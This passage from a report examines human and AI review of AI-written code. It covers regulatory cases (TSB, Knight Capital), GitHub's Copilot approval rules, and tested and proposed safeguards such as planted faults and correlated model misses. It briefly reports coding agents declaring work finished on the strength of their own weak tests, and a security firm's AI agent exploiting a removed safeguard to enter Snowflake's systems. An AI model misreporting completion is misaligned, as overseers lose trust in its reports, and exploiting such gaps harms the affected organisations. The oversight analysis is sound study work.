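The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, explains how Abarca fell short. Two weeks before the move, SABIS sent him a letter saying it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from other suppliers, some of which had not yet arrived. These confirmations were partly statements of good intention or expectation, not evidence of completed work. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned them. He told the board it could rely on SABIS's letter, but the board's papers did not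 include it.

Several services had already gone live and had problems, yet he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job. The PRA fined him £116,600, which it cut to £81,620 because he settled early. Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) reports that TSB itself was fined £48.65 million, including a penalty from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers.

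| | Knight Capital | TSB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing check | A second technician to compare the servers | A proper challenge to the supplier's assurances |
| Penalty on the firm | $12 million | £48.65 million |
| Penalty on an individual | None in the SEC's order | £81,620 for the chief information officer |

Abarca could be held personally accountable under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which banks record each senior manager's responsibilities in writing. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area. The notice did not hold Abarca responsible for writing or approving faulty code. He also had much of the knowledge and control that make blame fair, since he knew about the earlier problems and had played a key part in postponing the move once before.

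A technology chief who assures her board that people review all AI-written code could be in a similar position. If her only evidence is a count of approvals or a promise from the coding agent's vendor, that evidence is much like SABIS's letter. This is an inference, because the TSB case did not involve AI, but the PRA's objection to relying on untested assurances would apply equally. An engineer who approves one bad change is in a much less similar position.

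### What financial regulators expect in 2026

The UK has no special approval rule for AI-written code in finance. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage the risks under existing ones, including those for senior managers. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of accountability and assurance it expects.

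The FCA is still working out its longer-term approach. The same month, it launched the Mills Review to examine how it should regulate financial services as AI develops through 2030 and beyond. CMS (2026), another law firm, reports that one of the review's themes is accountability for AI agents that act on their own.

On 2 September the FCA published observations from firms about how the most advanced AI models affect cybersecurity, governance and the handling of software weaknesses. The page sets no new rules or expectations (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026), but it does discuss how the controls and processes around a model help make its output safe and reliable. A bank could use the page to compare its practices with those of other firms, but not to settle whether a person who requests code from an AI agent may also approve it.

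In the United States, the duties in the Knight case and section 404 concern whether a firm's controls work, whoever wrote its software. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate way to stop its router from sending erroneous orders and no proper check on new installations. Its reasoning did not depend on who wrote the code, so a broker could not defend the same gaps by pointing out that an AI agent wrote it.

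## Safeguards that could make review more reliable

Financial regulators mostly leave companies to work out how their reviewers could find more faults. Researchers and practitioners have proposed many safeguards but tested only some, often on AI reviewers or on tasks unlike code review.

### Smaller changes and shorter queues

A team can ask requesters to split a large change into pieces that each do one thing. The best evidence for this comes from Yang and colleagues' benchmark of AI reviewers, in which the odds of finding a bug were about 40% lower for changes one standard deviation larger than average (on a logarithmic scale). The AI reviewers also did worse on changes that mixed source code, tests and settings. Older studies cited in the paper found that people also review large changes less effectively. These findings are correlations, and the largest changes may also contain the hardest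 bugs.

A 2,000-line change takes about as long to read when it is split into ten pieces of 200 lines, and each piece needs its own approval. A reviewer can also miss a fault in how two pieces work together, for example if one adds an infusion pump's unit switch and another adds the conversion.

Limiting the review queue would protect reading time more directly. A team might allow each reviewer five open requests and make everyone else wait or help with reviewing. In the earlier calculation, a team that accepted only 100 of its 200 changes for review could still spend 40 minutes on each, but the other 100 would have to wait. Osmani describes how the maintainers of the programming language OCaml turned away a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request because nobody had time to review it. Queue limits remain a proposal, and this report has no data on how many more faults reviewers would find with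 them.

### Evidence from the requester

Osmani recommends a summary of purpose, proof and risk, which gives the reviewer something to compare with the code. If the person requesting the online shop's change writes "a lost reply must never lead to a second charge", the reviewer can look for the code that prevents this.

A statement of intent can also mislead reviewers. Yang and colleagues describe a faulty change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, that every AI model they tested endorsed. According to both the pull request's description and a comment in the code, the faulty line worked as intended. A human reviewer in a hurry could make the same mistake.

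Writing the statement takes a requester a few minutes. If she has the agent write it, it may describe what the code does instead of what she wanted, which gives the reviewer no independent information. Osmani's format is a practitioner's proposal, and nobody in these sources has tested whether it helps reviewers catch more errors. A log or screenshot of the working change is at least harder to produce by accident than a claim that it works.

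### GitHub's rules on who may approve

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* covers the question that the payment-card standard leaves open, though only for one agent. If a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval does not count towards the requirement, so someone else must also approve before the merge. If an agent works through a person's own account, GitHub treats that person as the author, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Neither rule ensures a second person's approval in a project that requires no approvals.

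However, the second approver no longer has to be a person. On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required approvals. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and the approval lapses if anyone adds to the change. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own agent. It is unclear from the announcements whether Copilot may approve that agent's work. A team that requires one approval and turns the feature on could merge a programmer's change without a second person seeing it.

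An independent human approver ensures that someone besides the requester looks at the work, but no experiment cited here measures how many more faults in AI-written code a second person catches. In the visual-search experiments, having two people search together helped little. Independent approval takes a second person's time, which was also the problem with Amazon's disputed senior sign-off.

### Rotation and approval streaks

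Yu and colleagues suggest three safeguards but did not test them. They would rotate reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' work, recheck changes when one person has approved many in a row, and show reviewers their own approval rates alongside the defects that later appeared.

Rotating reviewers might limit habituation, but it sends changes to people who know the relevant code less well. A long streak of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95% of an agent's changes deserve approval, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve all 20 changes in a given run about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Having someone else reread those 20 changes is useful because it could reveal faults the first reviewer missed. A dashboard that showed only approval rates might just encourage reviewers to reject a few harmless changes.

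### Planting faults to measure detection

An organisation can test how well its reviewers detect faults by adding known faults to changes, recording whether the reviewers notice them, and removing them before the changes go into use. Airport security services do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, and find 30 real faults over the same period. If the real faults are equally easy to find, there were about 50 of them, and reviewers missed about 20. This estimate is rough, because catching 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%. It can show that a team misses many faults, but it is too imprecise to rank the team's members. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than real ones, so an organisation would do better to copy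 faults from its past incidents than to invent simple slips.

The experiments with programmers and doctors show that planted faults can be used to measure how well reviewers detect faults in a controlled setting. None of the workplace studies above used them. Planted faults might also improve detection. In visual search, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms.

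The main danger of testing reviewers with planted faults is that a fault reaches users, so the software should automatically block any change containing one from being merged. A hospital would need to hold back a reply containing a planted error after the doctor pressed send. Reviewers should also know that such tests happen. In 2021, Linux kernel developers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had sent them deliberately faulty changes without asking.

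### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredients to swap to reduce the carbohydrates. One group had to choose before seeing an AI system's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these groups were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs.

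A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less, whether or not it was right, and were no slower. Judging first may therefore make people more independent without making them more accurate.

Neither experiment involved drafted replies or code. A hospital could try the idea by showing the doctor only the patient's message until she types the most serious condition it might indicate. A doctor who had just typed "ketoacidosis" would be much less likely to send a reply about a stomach virus. Doing this for sixty messages a day could use up the little time the drafts save, so the hospital might limit it to messages that report new symptoms. Similarly, a code reviewer could read the request and list what might go wrong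 before opening the agent's change.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

The 1,000 bugs in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues came from 98 public projects. Half were bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out and the author had fixed before merging. The other half had escaped review, and the researchers found them by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines. Language models filtered out weak cases, and the researchers judged 37 of a random sample of 40 to be valid. The researchers did not tell the AI reviewers that each change contained a bug.

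The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, had these detection rates within its first five comments:

| Bugs | Best AI reviewer | Human reviewers at the time | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People caught them before merging | 79.6% | 100% | 100% |
| People found them after merging | 64.2% | 0% | 64.2% |
| All | 71.9% | 50% | 82.1% |

The human figures of 100% and 0% follow from how the researchers chose the bugs, so the table can't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The best AI reviewer found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that had got past human review, but missed a fifth of those that people had caught. People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI reviewers at spotting severe bugs. The test excludes bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

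The benchmark does not report a false-alarm rate. The best system made about six comments per change, and those that did not match the known bug could have been correct, trivial or wrong. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measure, using language models to judge whether each comment was useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78% on usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known defects. Most of the models tested are now old, but the gap is a reason not to judge a tool by how sensible its comments sound.

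Judging whether code is correct seems to be harder for models than identifying a bug somewhere in a list of five comments. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that models gave the right verdict only 53% of the time. Lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. A team that let such a reviewer approve merges would have to choose between accepting most faulty code and blocking about half of its correct code.

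Yang and colleagues conclude that companies could remove human review only for narrow changes that can do little harm. On a large company's private code, detection fell by up to 25 percentage points.

### Why two models can miss the same fault

A second AI system adds much less protection if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. For example, if the writing model takes a request for a "monthly" payment to mean one every 30 days, a reviewing model trained on similar text may interpret it the same way.

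Suppose an agent's first draft has 100 faults. When it checks its own work, it catches 70 and misses 30. A reviewing model, tested on the same 100 faults, would also miss 30. The number that escape both depends on how much the two sets overlap:

| | Reviewer's misses among the agent's 30 | Reviewer's misses among the other 70 | Faults that escape both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The misses are unrelated | 9 | 21 | 9 |
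| The misses mostly coincide | 24 | 6 | 24 |

The reviewer has a 70% detection rate in both rows, but in the second row it catches only six of the 30 faults that reach it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the more general point that when two reviewers are closely correlated, their joint miss rate approaches that of one reviewer alone.

A model reviewing its own work catches some errors but misses others. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that reviewed their own vulnerable code recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in AI-written code and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of them, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so that model may have been a better reviewer.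 Song also found gaps in the records for some of the same-model reviews.

Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than combining three reviews from the same model. A company should therefore test a second model on faults its writing agent has missed, rather than assume that a different brand makes the check independent.

### The case for not reading the code

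Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, announced on 23 July 2026 that he no longer read any code his agents wrote. If he read it, he would lose the advantage of their speed. He relied instead on several kinds of tests, quality measurements and other automatic checks, which he called "extreme constraints". Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes his comparison with compilers, whose output programmers don't review either.

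The comparison is strained, because a compiler translates exact instructions by fixed rules, while a written request can mean several things. But Martin still wanted the agents' work checked. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes August posts in which Martin had agents audit each other's fixes and advised people to read those audits very carefully. He estimated a fivefold productivity gain after accounting for all the checks. According to Seemann, by October Martin had "walked back on his harness use", meaning his use of the tools around the agents. Seemann gives no details, so it is unclear whether Martin has gone back to reading the code.

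Seemann argues that an automated process only needs to be better than the human one, not perfect, because human readers miss faults too. His first reaction was to ask how anyone could know that unread code is correct, but he then dismissed the question as a reflex. He sees no inherent barrier to an automated process outperforming human readers, though he does not claim that anyone has built one that does. Few companies could compare the two today, since they don't know how many faults their own reviewers miss.

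Even with fewer faults, some would remain, and Seemann still worries about who would be responsible for a serious one. He compares the situation to Denmark's approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system in June 2026, which left the driver responsible, and expects people to take the risk.

Automatic checks can be better than a reader at stopping a known kind of mistake. Goldsmith describes a June 2026 change to a public project of the data company Snowflake that removed a safeguard against malicious text. GitHub's Copilot Autofix had either written the flaw or failed to catch it. Five days later, a security firm's AI agent used the gap to get into Snowflake's internal project-tracking system. A short program could block any change that deletes such a safeguard, however reassuring the change's description. Goldsmith assumes a person approved the change but has no record of the review. His firm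 sells agent set-ups with this kind of check.

In *Software 2.0*, a developer who rarely reviews the AI-written code in his security tool says this can work under certain conditions, including narrow, detailed tasks and quick feedback. He thinks most projects do not meet those conditions.

### Who vouches for the tests

Agents often write both the code and its tests. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the last, and checked the results with hidden tests based on tests by the projects' human developers. The agents declared work finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the series. Some drop is expected, because 20 independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. But requests that followed an unnoticed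 mistake also failed about twice as often.

Telling an agent only that its work had failed and letting it make one repair after each failure raised completion of the series from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also broke other tests more often.

Mutation testing, one of Martin's checks, measures how sensitive tests are to changes in the code. A program makes small changes, such as replacing 30 with 31, and counts how often a test fails. The mutation score could be perfect even if the code does the wrong thing. For example, a customer might want payment on the first of the month, but an agent might code "monthly" as every 30 days and write a test that expects 30 days. That test would fail, as it should, when the number changes. Mutation testing also cannot reveal a missing safeguard, because there is no code to change.

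Someone therefore has to vouch for the expected results, using a source other than the code. For example, a reviewer could confirm with the customer that a payment due on 1 February is followed by one on 1 March. She could approve twenty such examples in plain language far more quickly than she could read 2,000 lines of code, and she would know what she was approving. Her approval would not cover situations that nobody thought to include.

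### Better detection or a better record

| Safeguard | Effect on detection | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller changes | Probably higher | Correlations, strongest for AI reviewers |
| Queue limits | Higher if reviewers use the time to read | Proposed |
| Requester's statement | Higher for faults that contradict it, but it can mislead | Proposed |
| Second human approver | Depends on whether that person reads the change | Common practice, effect unmeasured |
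| Rotation | Unclear | Proposed |
| Rereading approval streaks | Higher if the second reader finds missed faults | Proposed |
| Planted faults | Measures detection and may raise it | Tested in laboratories |
| Judging first | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, perhaps fewer right ones too | Tested on other tasks |
| AI reviewer | Higher, with an uncertain number of false alarms | Tested on past bugs |
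| Tests from an independent source | Higher for the cases they cover | Tested on coding agents |

Requiring a second person's approval, labelling AI-written code and showing approval rates on a dashboard mainly improve the record, which helps an investigator find out who agreed to a change. The second approval also makes it harder for one dishonest person to act alone. None of these measures makes a fault easier to see. To test whether a new rule helps reviewers catch more faults, an organisation could plant similar faults before and after introducing the rule and compare how many are caught.
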